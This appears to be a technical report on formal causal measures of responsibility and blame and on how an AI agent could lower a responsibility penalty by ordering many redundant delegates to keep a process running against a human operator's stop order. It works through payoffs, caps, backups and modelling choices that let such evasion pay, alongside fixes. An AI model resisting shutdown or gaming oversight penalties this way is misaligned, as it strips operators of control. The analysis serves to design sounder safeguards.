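# How an agent can dilute its measured responsibility through redundant delegates, and how to prevent it

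## How causal models measure degrees of responsibility and blame

A formal measure of responsibility assigns a number to an action for its part in an outcome. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about how to divide responsibility for an outcome among the people who caused it, and since the early 2000s computer scientists have written rules precise enough to calculate each share. Under these rules, an action often gets a lower number when other causes would have produced the same outcome without it.

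This property becomes a problem once the number affects incentives. Suppose the designers of an AI agent, a software system that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal, impose a responsibility penalty, which penalizes the agent for any harm in proportion to its measured responsibility for it. An agent that can create other agents or give them orders is a delegator, and those other agents are its delegates. By setting many delegates to produce the same harm, each of them sufficient alone, the delegator might make the harm nearly certain while every single action in the arrangement has a low degree of responsibility. Whether this works depends on the details of the measure, starting with what counts as a cause.

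Suppose a human operator orders a running process to be stopped. An agent has n delegates, each of which can act to keep the process running, and the order fails if at least m of them do so.

### Causal models and the but-for test

A causal model describes such a situation by variables and equations, where each equation states how one variable gets its value from the others. For the stop order, let D1, …, Dn stand for the delegates, with Di = 1 if delegate i keeps the process running and Di = 0 if it complies. Let R = 1 if the process is still running after the order. The equation for R is then:

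R = 1 if D1 + … + Dn ≥ m, and R = 0 otherwise.

The variables Di and R are endogenous, which means that equations inside the model determine their values. Exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, represent the causes of the delegates' conduct, such as their instructions. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the context determines the values of all the endogenous variables.

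*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the equals sign in these equations to assignment in a programming language, because the right-hand side sets the left and not the reverse. This asymmetry lets a model answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. To answer such a question, we intervene on a variable, which means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations unchanged. If three delegates keep the process running and one would have been enough, setting D1 to 0 by intervention leaves D2 and D3 at 1, so R stays at 1.

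An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Courts use this but-for test widely in tort cases, and it goes back at least to David Hume in 1748. Interventions make the test exact. An action is critical when changing it alone would change the outcome, so a critical action is a but-for cause.

The but-for test works well for a single gunshot but badly when several people act and any one of their actions would have been enough. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Both rocks hit at the same instant, and either one would have shattered the glass. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would still have broken the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause. The same is true of his, so by this test neither throw caused the bottle to break. This is called overdetermination: there were more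 causes than the outcome required, so no single one was critical. The three delegates above are in the same position as the children.

### Two definitions of an actual cause

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, proposed to keep the but-for test but to apply it under a contingency, i.e. a hypothetical change to some of the other variables. Suzy's throw makes no difference as things stand, but it makes all the difference if Billy keeps his rock in his hand. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out this original definition in three conditions. In a model M with a given context, the event X = x is a cause of the outcome φ if:

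- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** The endogenous variables divide into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and there are alternative values x′ for X and w′ for W such that:
  - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ. The outcome does not occur if X and W take their alternative values.
  - (b) [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset Z′ of the rest of Z. The outcome does occur if X keeps its actual value while W takes the alternative one, even if any of the other variables in Z go back to their actual values z\*.
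- **AC3.** X = x is minimal, i.e. no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

The square brackets contain interventions, and the formula after them is what would then be true. Z contains the variables on the causal path from X to the outcome, and W contains all the other variables.

For the two simultaneous rocks, we can put Billy's throw in W and set it to "does not throw". If Suzy does not throw either, the bottle survives, which satisfies (a). If she throws, it breaks, which satisfies (b). Her throw is therefore a cause and, by the same argument, so is Billy's.

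Clause (b) matters when one rock arrives first, as Suzy's does in the usual version of the example. Billy's throw is accurate, but the bottle is already broken when his rock gets there. Most people would call Suzy's throw the cause and not Billy's. To give that answer, the model needs two more variables, one for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and one for whether Billy's does. Under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, Billy's throw satisfies clause (a), since the bottle survives if neither of them throws. But clause (b) requires the bottle to break even when "Billy's rock hits" is set back to its actual value, which is no. The bottle does not break in that case, so Billy's throw fails the test.

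Within a few years, Halpern and Pearl had to revise the definition because it counted some events as causes that should not qualify. Suppose that A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner with his own gun. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death because the death would depend on it if B fired and C did not. Halpern and Pearl tightened clause (b) in 2005 to exclude such cases, but other counterexamples followed.

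Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then took a simpler course and gave up hypothetical values for the other variables altogether. Under the modified definition a contingency may only hold variables at the values they actually had. In symbols, the whole of AC2 becomes:

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w is the actual value of W.

Clause (b) then follows automatically, so the definition drops it. When Suzy's rock arrives first, if we hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of no and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. The outcome does not depend on Billy's throw, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

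The modified definition has a drawback when both rocks hit the bottle at the same time. If Billy's throw is held at its actual value, the bottle breaks whether or not Suzy throws, so her throw is no longer a cause by itself. The bottle stays intact only if both throws change, so the two throws form a joint cause and each is "part of a cause". Halpern suggests that such parts are often what people ordinarily call causes. He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones.

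In Halpern's example of two polluters, whether each company counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, neither company is a cause alone, but the two together are a joint cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the modified definition, but under the earlier definitions, whether B is a cause depends, oddly, on whether A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern is not sure what the right answer is in this last case.

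He still considers the modified version better than the other two, mainly because it fits intuition in more examples. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) defends the same preference on the ground that only the modified version can naturally be read as a formal statement of the NESS test. Under this test from legal theory, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome.

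### The degree of responsibility

All of these definitions are all-or-nothing. Under the original definition, every voter is a cause of Mr. B's victory if he wins an election 11–0, and so is each of his six supporters if he wins 6–5. Yet a vote in the close election seems to count for more. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility captures this difference by measuring how far the actual situation is from one in which the action would have been critical.

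The degree of responsibility of X = x for φ is 0 if X = x is not a cause of φ. Otherwise it is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the least number of other variables that must change from their actual values to make X = x critical.

If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of his supporters could give his opponent the election by switching their vote. No other vote has to change first, so k = 0 and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. The five who voted against him have degree 0, since they did not cause his victory. If he wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one voter's switch can change the outcome, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. If he wins 1001–0, the degree falls to 1/501.

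Chockler and Halpern built this measure on the original definition, which let them assume that a cause is always a single event, as *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out. That assumption suits the stop order, where each delegate's decision to keep the process running is a single event.

The general case, worked here from the definition, takes only a few lines. Suppose that all n delegates keep the process running and that the order fails if at least m do. Pick any one delegate. Its action is critical exactly when m − 1 of the others are acting, because then the process continues with this delegate and stops without it. At present n − 1 others are acting. The number that must change is therefore (n − 1) − (m − 1) = n − m. With fewer changes, at least m of the others remain active and the chosen delegate makes no difference. So k = n − m, and the degree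 of responsibility of each delegate's action is

1/(n − m + 1).

The same formula applies to the election. When eleven people vote for the winner and a majority is six, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(11 − 6 + 1) = 1/6. It rises to 1 if only six people vote for the winner, because all six votes are then necessary.

| Delegates acting (n) | Number sufficient to defeat the order (m) | Changes before one is critical (k) | Degree of each action |
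|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 1/20 |

Adding delegates lowers each one's degree of responsibility only if the delegates are redundant. If any one of n delegates is enough (m = 1), each has degree 1/n. If twenty delegates must all act, each has degree 1, the same as a delegate acting alone, so cutting a harm into many small indispensable steps does not lower the degree. In Halpern's example of a forest fire that starts after a lightning strike and an arsonist's match, each has degree 1/2 if either would have started the fire alone, and degree 1 if the fire required both.

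The modified definition gives the same formula if an action's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest joint cause to which it belongs. The 2015 paper attaches no degree to the modified definition, but this is the obvious candidate. With no variables besides the Di and R, a set of delegates is a joint cause if changing all of them together would have stopped the process and changing any fewer of them would not. Exactly m − 1 delegates then remain unchanged, so every joint cause has n − m + 1 members, or six voters in the 11–0 election.

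The sum of these degrees varies from case to case. It is 5 for five necessary links, 1 for five redundant delegates, and 11/6 for the eleven voters. Halpern warns that the degree does not behave like a probability, although it lies between 0 and 1.

### Low degrees as a mark of fault tolerance

The quantity n − m + 1 is the number of delegates that must fail at once before the process stops. Chockler and Halpern noticed this link between responsibility and fault tolerance and considered it useful. They observe that a component that is critical to an outcome has degree 1, so the builder of a fault-tolerant system has to make sure that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. Their example comes from program verification, which is proving that a program or circuit meets its specification. If the specification requires that some condition eventually hold, and the condition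 holds in three states of the system, each state has degree 1/3 and the system can survive the simultaneous failure of any two.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives a similar case. A system receives one request and then issues three grants, and the specification says that every request must eventually lead to a grant. Deleting any one grant leaves the specification satisfied, so none of the three matters under a standard check based on the but-for test. Each grant nevertheless has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Chockler adds that computing exact degrees is intractable for all but very small systems, but that looking only for causes above some threshold is manageable.

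In verification, a low degree of responsibility is a good sign for a design because it means that the desired outcome will survive several failures. The degree is calculated the same way when the outcome is a harm, so a degree of 1/20 for each of twenty delegates means that the operator would have to stop all twenty to enforce the order.

### Sensitivity to the choice of variables

Both the verdict on causation and the degree of responsibility depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Chockler and Halpern show this by modelling the same 11–0 election in two ways. If each voter has a separate variable, voter 1's degree is 1/6. If voter 1 has a variable and a single variable records the other ten votes, voter 1's degree is 1/2, because only one variable has to change to bring the count to 6–5 (k = 1). They remark that suitable weights on the variables would deal with the discrepancy,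 and that modellers need to know how their choices affect the result.

Adding variables for the mechanism can have an even larger effect. In the forest fire where either source would have been enough, Halpern adds three variables that record whether the fire came from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both. If "lightning alone" and "match alone" are held at their actual value of no and the lightning is removed, there is no fire by any of the three routes, so the lightning becomes a cause by itself even under the modified definition. By this report's calculation with the 2004 formula, its degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1, because no variable had to leave its actual value. Halpern considers this a merit, because if the variables are in the model, someone presumably cares how the fire came about. When the measure is used to govern an agent's conduct, this also gives whoever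 writes the model a large influence over the agent's measured responsibility.

The bottle example is more disputed. When Suzy's rock arrives first and the model records which rock hits, Billy's throw has degree 0, but Suzy's may have degree 1 or 1/2. Hers is 1 if the modeller may hold Billy's rock at "misses" while imagining that Suzy does not throw. One may object that this contingency is unreasonable, since Billy's aim is perfect and he would have hit the bottle if it were still standing. Chockler and Halpern allow for a list of permissible settings that excludes it. The nearest contingency is then one in which Billy does not throw, which is one change, so Suzy's degree is 1/2. Billy's rock is a standby backup because it would have broken the bottle only if Suzy's had not. Whether a backup lowers the responsibility of the action that did the damage therefore depends on which hypothetical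 situations the modeller admits.

### The degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes full knowledge of the facts and of how the world works, which people and machines lack when they act. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death despite having had no reason to expect it. For such cases, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting.

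An agent's beliefs take the form of a set K of situations that it considers possible, each consisting of a model M and a context u, together with a probability Pr for each. The degree of blame for performing X = x is

Σ dr(M, u) · Pr(M, u), summed over the situations in K,

where dr(M, u) is the degree of responsibility that X = x would have for the outcome if the agent performed it in that situation.

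Their example, which they credit to the philosopher Tim Williamson, is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has a live bullet and nine have blanks, and nobody in the squad knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have degree 0. Each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10, because before firing he considered ten situations equally likely, and his shot would be fatal in one of them.

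Each marksman's degree of blame is also 1/10 if all ten rifles are loaded, every shot is sufficient to kill, and the whole squad knows it. The m-of-n formula gives each marksman a degree of responsibility of 1/10, and his degree of blame is the same because nobody is uncertain of anything. The degree of blame therefore does not distinguish the original story, where it is low because each man is probably harmless, from this one, where it is low because nine other shots are as certainly lethal as his.

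A delegate's degree of blame can depend on both uncertainty and redundancy. Suppose that one delegate is enough to keep the process running, and that a delegate doing so thinks it equally likely that it is the only one and that four others are doing the same. Its degree of blame is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1/5 = 3/5. As it becomes more confident that the four others are also keeping the process running, its degree of blame falls towards 1/5.

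An agent can be fully responsible for an outcome but have no blame for it. A marksman who kills someone while wrongly convinced that his rifle holds a blank has degree of responsibility 1 and degree of blame 0. The degree of blame depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. The doctor in Chockler and Halpern's example did not know that the drug was dangerous for patients with high blood pressure, so his blame is 0 relative to his actual beliefs. A lawyer would reply that the danger is well documented and that he should have checked. His blame is high relative to the beliefs he ought to have had. The calculation can also use what the doctor believes after the death, which will usually raise the figure again. The definition works with any of these three sets of beliefs, and Chockler and Halpern report that different legal theories have treated each as relevant.

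### Criticality and moral responsibility

Chockler and Halpern do not present their definitions as a theory of moral responsibility. The definitions deliberately ignore an agent's intentions and the alternatives open to it, which Chockler and Halpern say both seem necessary for moral questions. The degree of blame depends on an agent's beliefs, but neither measure depends on its reasons for acting. If two delegators with the same beliefs set up the same twenty delegates, one for reliability and the other to lower a penalty, they get the same degrees of responsibility and blame.

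They also concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, since it records only how close an action came to being decisive. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have degree 1, although the second could fairly object that ninety-nine others voted the same way.

Ten years later Halpern called the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and listed some alternatives. One would count how many different changes make an action critical, whereas the 2004 measure uses only the smallest. Another would replace 1/(k + 1) with 1/2ᵏ, so that the degree shrinks exponentially. For the stop order, redundancy would then lower the degree much more: each of five redundant delegates would have degree 1/16 instead of 1/5, and each of twenty would have less than two millionths. Necessary links would still have degree 1.

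## How redundant delegates lower the penalty while making the harm more certain

The degree 1/n is harmless as a description of what n redundant delegates did, but it becomes a problem when the agent that chooses n is also penalised according to its degree of responsibility. Researchers on multi-agent systems have already proposed agents that take their own responsibility into account. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent a utility function that combines its reward with its degree of responsibility for a bad outcome, and compute which strategies are stable when every agent maximises its own utility. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) argues that an ethical artificial agent should anticipate its own responsibility to avoid blame and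 sanctions. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) is closer to a cap on responsibility, since it considers selecting strategies under which an agent cannot be responsible for some negative outcome. These proposals measure responsibility differently from Chockler and Halpern (Mu and Najib use Shapley shares, which divide a fixed total among the agents), so the results below do not automatically apply to them.

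*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for AI agents that break up a task and hand the parts to other agents, along with authority and responsibility. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the chance to delegate weakens restraint. It tested six language models on hazardous tasks, and some refused far less often when they could pass the task to a subordinate. However, the delegating models were also under added pressure to finish, and none faced a responsibility penalty or had redundant subordinates.

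### Separate orders to reliable delegates

Suppose one delegate is enough to keep the process running after the operator's stop order (m = 1). The delegator gains b if the process keeps running, which is the harm, and loses c for each delegate. Its responsibility penalty is λ times the highest degree of responsibility of any single order it gives. It sends a separate order to each of n delegates, and every delegate obeys.

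Each of these orders has degree 1/n under both definitions, just as each redundant delegate's action does. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives an action degree 1/k under the modified definition. To find k, add the number of members in a joint cause that includes the action to the number of variables that must be held at their actual values for the test to succeed, and take the smallest such total. No variable has to be held fixed here, so k = n. In a similar example from the paper, a plan needs n tasks and nobody performs any of them, so the n omissions form one joint cause of the plan's failure. An agent that wanted to wreck the plan could therefore lower the degree of each omission by neglecting more tasks.

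The delegator's payoff, worked here from these degrees, is

b − λ/n − cn

if it gives n orders, and 0 if it gives none and lets the process stop. Each additional delegate lowers the penalty λ/n and raises the cost cn. The derivative with respect to n is λ/n² − c, which is zero at n = √(λ/c). At that point the penalty and the cost both equal √(λc), so the best payoff is b − 2√(λc), and the harm pays if

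b > 2√(λc).

This treats n as a continuous quantity. Rounding to a whole number makes little difference unless the best n is very small.

For example, let b = 1, λ = 10 and c = 0.01. The penalty for full responsibility is then ten times the gain from the harm.

| Separate orders (n) | Penalty (10/n) | Cost of delegates | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.01 | −9.01 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.05 | −1.05 |
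| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 88 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The penalty easily deters a delegator that can use only one delegate, but using anywhere from 12 to 88 delegates makes the harm profitable, and 32 is best for the delegator. To deter every such plan, λ must exceed b²/(4c), which is 25 in this example, while 0.99 would be enough against a single delegate.

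The required λ also grows as the agent gives up less payoff for each delegate. If it gives up 0.001 per delegate, λ must exceed 250, and if it gives up 0.0001, λ must exceed 2,500. When the delegates are copies of a program, the agent may well give up that little relative to what it gains. Large penalties can also deter useful actions. With λ = 25, an action worth 1 to the agent is no longer worth taking if it has a 4 per cent chance of making the agent fully responsible for an accident. With λ = 250, a 0.4 per cent chance is enough to rule it out.

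A higher threshold does little to protect the operator. If at least m delegates must act to keep the process running, each order has a degree of responsibility of 1/(n − m + 1), so the delegator needs m − 1 more delegates to reach the same degree as before. This lowers its best payoff by c(m − 1). With m = 5 in the example, the delegator still gets a payoff of about 0.33 by using 36 delegates.

Halpern's suggested alternative formula, 1/2ᵏ, makes the problem much worse. Each of n redundant orders then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 10, the delegator does best with only ten delegates, for a payoff of 0.88. Deterring it at every n would require λ to exceed 3 × 10²⁷.

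A cap on responsibility fails in a similar way. Suppose the designers forbid any order with a degree of responsibility above 0.1. The delegator may not give one to nine redundant orders, but it may give ten. Its payoff is then 0.90, since only the delegates' cost is subtracted. The cap thus permits a plan that the operator can defeat only by stopping all ten delegates, while forbidding one that the operator could defeat by stopping a single delegate. To make the harm unprofitable, the designers would have to set the cap below c/b, which is 0.01 here.

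Chockler and Halpern report that in program verification, many states with low degrees of responsibility usually mean that the specification is incomplete or that the system has redundant states. An auditor could treat ten orders of degree 0.1 as a similar warning. The cap cannot detect this pattern because it compares only the highest degree with a limit.

### Unreliable delegates

One reliable delegate is enough to make the harm certain, so adding more only lowers the penalty. If delegates can fail, perhaps because the operator shuts some of them down in time, adding more also makes the harm more likely. Suppose each delegate that receives an order keeps the process running with probability p, independently of the others. The process stops only if all n delegates fail, so the probability of the harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

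The delegator does not know in advance which delegates will succeed, so the penalty now applies to each order's degree of blame, which is its expected degree of responsibility. This can be derived as follows (worked here). Let S be the number of delegates that succeed. An order whose delegate fails has degree 0. An order whose delegate succeeds has degree 1/S, because S − 1 other successful delegates would have to drop out before it became critical. Whenever the harm occurs, then, S orders have degree 1/S each, and the degrees of all n orders add up to exactly 1. When it does not occur, they add up to 0. The expected total is therefore the probability of the harm. Since the n orders are in identical positions, each has an equal part of that total:

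degree of blame of each order = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/n.

The calculation assumes that the delegator, when it gives one order, already expects to give the others. It also treats each delegate's reliability as part of the context, which a contingency cannot change. If a contingency could change it, the original definition might count an order as a cause even though the delegate failed, just as it counted loading a gun that nobody fired as a cause.

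| Orders (n) | Harm, p = 0.5 | Blame per order, p = 0.5 | Harm, p = 0.1 | Blame per order, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.190 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.194 | 0.410 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.651 | 0.065 |

When each delegate has an even chance of success, going from one order to ten raises the probability of the harm from one half to almost certainty and cuts the blame for each order to a fifth of what it was. When each has only one chance in ten, the blame falls more slowly because two delegates are unlikely at first to both succeed. But a cap of 0.1 on the blame per order then gives no protection. A single order is already within that cap, and adding orders can only lower the blame for each, so the delegator can add them until the harm is practically certain.

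Unreliable delegates also reduce the delegator's payoff only slightly. With b = 1, λ = 10 and c = 0.01 as before, the best number of delegates rises from 32 to 35 if each fails nine times out of ten. The harm then occurs with a probability of about 0.975, and the delegator's expected payoff is about 0.35, compared with 0.37 for perfectly reliable delegates.

If delegates tend to fail together, as copies of the same program might, adding more of them still lowers the blame for each order but does less to make the harm certain. Each order's blame is still the probability of the harm divided by n, because the derivation assumed only that the orders are in identical positions. The harm becomes more likely only if the delegates sometimes fail separately. If ten delegates always succeed or fail together, and succeed with probability 0.5, the probability of the harm stays at 0.5 while the blame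 per order falls to 0.05.

### One order to all the delegates

The dilution disappears if the delegator directs all the delegates with one order. Let O = 1 if it gives this order, let Di = O for every delegate i, and let R = 1 if at least one delegate acts. Setting O to 0 sets every Di to 0, and the process stops. The order is therefore a but-for cause of the harm, and its degree of responsibility is 1 however many delegates receive it. This holds under both the original and modified definitions, because Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under every version. His 2015 paper has a model of this form, in which A causes both B and C, and either is enough for D. A is a but-for cause of D, although neither B nor C is.

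The delegator's payoff becomes b − λ − cn, so each additional delegate only lowers it by c. In the numerical example, any λ above 0.99 deters the harm, whereas λ had to exceed 25 when the orders were separate. If the delegates are unreliable, the single order has degree of responsibility 1 whenever at least one of them succeeds. The delegator's degree of blame therefore equals the probability of the harm, and adding delegates raises both equally. With p = 0.5, the blame is 0.5 for 1 delegate, 0.75 for 2, 0.969 for 5 and 0.999 for 10.

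The delegates' own degrees depend on the definition. With at least two reliable delegates, the derivations (worked here) are:

- **Original definition: 1/2 each.** Take the contingency in which the delegator does not give the order. All the other delegates then comply with the stop order, and the process runs if delegate i acts and stops if it does not. Clause (b) also holds, because delegate i's action is enough for the harm even if other delegates go back to their actual values. The contingency changes only one variable, O, since the other delegates' compliance follows from that change. So k = 1 and the degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, however many delegates there are.
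- **Modified definition: 1/n each.** A contingency may no longer set O to 0, because O is actually 1. One might try to put O and Di into a joint cause, but O is a cause by itself, so the pair is not minimal. The only joint cause that includes Di consists of all n delegates' actions, which gives a degree of 1/n by Alechina and colleagues' count.

This difference matters if the delegates are subject to a penalty too. With 32 delegates and λ = 10, each delegate's expected penalty would be 5 under the original definition and about 0.31 under the modified one.

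A delegator can also divide its delegates into groups and give one order to each group. With g groups of reliable delegates, each order has degree 1/g, regardless of group size. If a thousand delegates are split into two groups, each order has degree 1/2. Passing a single order through an intermediary does not help the delegator. If the delegator orders one delegate to give separate orders to 32 others, those 32 orders have low degrees, but the delegator's own order is still a but-for cause.

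### Choice of variables and unit of assessment

Whether the delegator has given one order or many depends partly on how its actions are described. Suppose it runs a short program that sends the same message to 32 delegates. A modeller can use one variable for whether the delegator ran the program, which then has degree 1, or 32 variables for the individual messages, each with degree 1/32. Both models correctly predict what would happen if any of their variables changed. In his 2014 paper, Halpern accepts that there is not necessarily a right model, and he sees it as an advantage that the approach turns disputes about causation into disputes about which model better represents the world. A delegator that knew how the modeller worked would have a reason to send its messages at different times and in different words, to make them look like separate decisions.

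A modeller can include both levels by adding a variable P for the delegator's decision to carry out the plan, with every separate order following from P. The decision then has degree 1. But if the penalty applies only to orders, the result again depends on the definition, by the same calculation as for the delegates above. Each order has degree 1/2 under the original definition, because cancelling the plan is a single change, and 1/n under the modified definition. With λ = 10, the penalty would be at least 5 under the original definition, which is enough to deter the delegator, but the delegator could still dilute its penalty under the modified one.

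Adding variables can remove the dilution even when the model has no variable for the plan. Halpern's forest fire example, which has variables for whether the lightning or the match started the fire alone, can be extended to n delegates (this report's own extension). Suppose the model records exactly which combination of delegates kept the process running, which in fact was all n of them. If order i is withdrawn while the variable for "all except delegate i" is held at its actual value of 0, no combination keeps the process running, and it stops. By the 2004 count, order i has degree 1, because no variable other than the order itself took a new value. By Alechina and colleagues' count, it has degree 1/2, because one variable had to stay fixed. Neither figure depends on n.

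A delegator can avoid measured responsibility when the model leaves out variables for its actions. Suppose it created n delegates with a disposition to keep the process running, and the model treats that disposition as part of the context. The model then includes no action by the delegator, so each delegate has a degree of responsibility of 1/n and the delegator has none.

The range of values that a variable can take also affects the degree of responsibility. In another of Halpern's examples, one voter controls eight votes and a second controls three, and both vote for the winner. If neither can split their votes, the second voter has degree 0, because the first decides the election alone. If the first voter could have split the eight votes four to four, the second has degree 1/2, because the three votes would then have decided the election. Similarly, the responsibility of someone else's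 three delegates can depend on whether the delegator could have ordered only some of its own eight to act.

Several of these choices depend on the unit of assessment, which is whatever the penalty assesses for responsibility. It can be a single order, an agent's whole course of action, or a group of agents. In the model with 32 separate orders, the delegator's penalty is based on its most responsible order. If the unit is instead the delegator's whole course of action, the test compares what it did with giving none of the orders, which would have let the process stop. The course of action then has degree 1, just like the single order that moves every delegate. Separate orders therefore dilute responsibility only if the model represents them separately and the penalty assesses them one at a time.

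### Standby backups and outside co-causes

A delegator can have low measured responsibility for an almost certain harm in three ways: through separate orders, standby backups, or outside co-causes.

Suppose the delegator orders one delegate to keep the process running and sets up r others as backups, each of which will step in if all those before it have failed. The first delegate succeeds, so the backups never act and have degree 0. The operator still faces the same obstacle as with r + 1 active delegates, because all r + 1 must fail before the process stops.

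As with Suzy's throw, the degree of the first order under the 2004 count depends on which contingencies the modeller admits. The degree is 1 if the modeller allows a case in which the first delegate fails to act and the backups stay idle. Otherwise the delegator has to disarm all r backups first, and the degree is 1/(r + 1). Alechina and colleagues' count also gives 1/(r + 1), because all r backups must stay fixed at "does not act" (worked here from their definition). With 31 backups, the first order's degree is then 1/32, the same as for each of 32 separate orders. But if one alarm activates all the backups, only the alarm has to stay fixed, and the degree is 1/2 for any number of backups.

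Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a poisoner whose degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2 only because he would have tried again. If we assess the delegator's whole course of action, including setting up the backups, the degree returns to 1.

An outside co-cause is something the delegator neither ordered nor created that is sufficient to cause the harm. For example, other companies' agents might be keeping the same process running for their own reasons. If there are q such agents, all certain to succeed, a single order by the delegator to a reliable delegate has degree of responsibility 1/(q + 1). Each of Halpern's two polluters is an outside co-cause for the other when either load alone would kill the fish.

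Outside co-causes are less useful to a delegator whose only aim is the harm, because they also reduce what it can achieve by acting. If they are certain to succeed, the process will keep running anyway, and the delegator gains nothing from giving an order. Suppose instead that five outside agents each succeed independently with probability 0.5. The harm then has a probability of 0.969 without the delegator's order and 1 with it, a gain of only 0.031. The order's degree of blame is 0.328, more than ten times that gain (worked here).

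The blame for a single order to a reliable delegate is at least as large as the increase in the probability of harm that the order causes. If no outside agent succeeds, the harm depends entirely on the order, which has degree 1. If some outside agents succeed, the harm would happen without the order, but the order still has a positive degree. A penalty with λ at least equal to b therefore deters the delegator from adding such an order, however many outside co-causes there are. When the delegator issues n separate orders of its own, however, it creates the redundancy itself, and together the orders raise the probability of the harm from 0 to 1.

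This protection has two limits. First, a cap ignores what the delegator gains, so nine reliable outside agents are enough to lower the degree for its order to 0.1, which the cap permits. Second, an agent may gain from its own part in the conduct and not from the harm, as a polluter gains from dumping waste cheaply but not from the fish it kills. Suppose that the delegator earns 1 for keeping the process running through its own delegate, whatever others do, with λ = 10 and c = 0.01 as before. Alone, it would lose 9.01. With 19 reliable outside agents doing the same, its penalty is 0.50 and its profit is 0.49. Assessing its whole course of action does not change this result, because the process would have kept running even if the delegator had done nothing. The degree rises to 1 only if the outside agents are included in a group that is assessed as a unit.

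## When redundancy leaves no one responsible

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of n redundant orders has a degree of responsibility of 1/n, so a large enough penalty can still deter the delegator. Several other measures fall to zero, or close to it, when a second cause would be enough to produce the harm. A penalty proportional to such a measure may deter nobody, however severe the designers make it.

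### The power to prevent the outcome

These measures go back to the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that people are morally responsible for something only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the principle its standard wording in a 1969 article that argued against it, but formal work still usually starts from it. The simplest formal version applies the but-for test to agents, and some logicians call this passive responsibility.

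If the penalty applies to each order separately, the delegator can avoid it under this test by adding a redundant order (worked here). A single order to a reliable delegate is critical and incurs the full penalty λ, but with two separate orders, neither is critical and there is no penalty. In the earlier example, where the harm adds 1 to the delegator's payoff and each delegate subtracts 0.01, two orders yield 0.98 whatever λ is. If m delegates must act to keep the process running, m + 1 orders avoid the penalty in the same way.

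A graded measure can have the same defect. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure how far one moving agent, such as a robot or a car, restricts the options of another. They compute which accelerations the affected agent j could choose over a short period without a collision, and write V for the size of this set. They then compare the actual V with what it would have been if the acting agent i had made the move that people would normally expect, such as keeping its speed and direction. Agent i's score is

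(V if i makes the expected move − actual V) / (V if i makes the expected move),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. In their example of a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path, the pedestrian has 30 per cent fewer options than if the robot had gone straight on, so the robot scores 0.3.

George and colleagues also consider a stationary agent between two others that are accelerating towards it. The middle agent cannot avoid a collision, yet each of the other two scores 0, because if either had stayed put, the other would still have hit it. George and colleagues call this overdetermination and refer it to theories of group responsibility.

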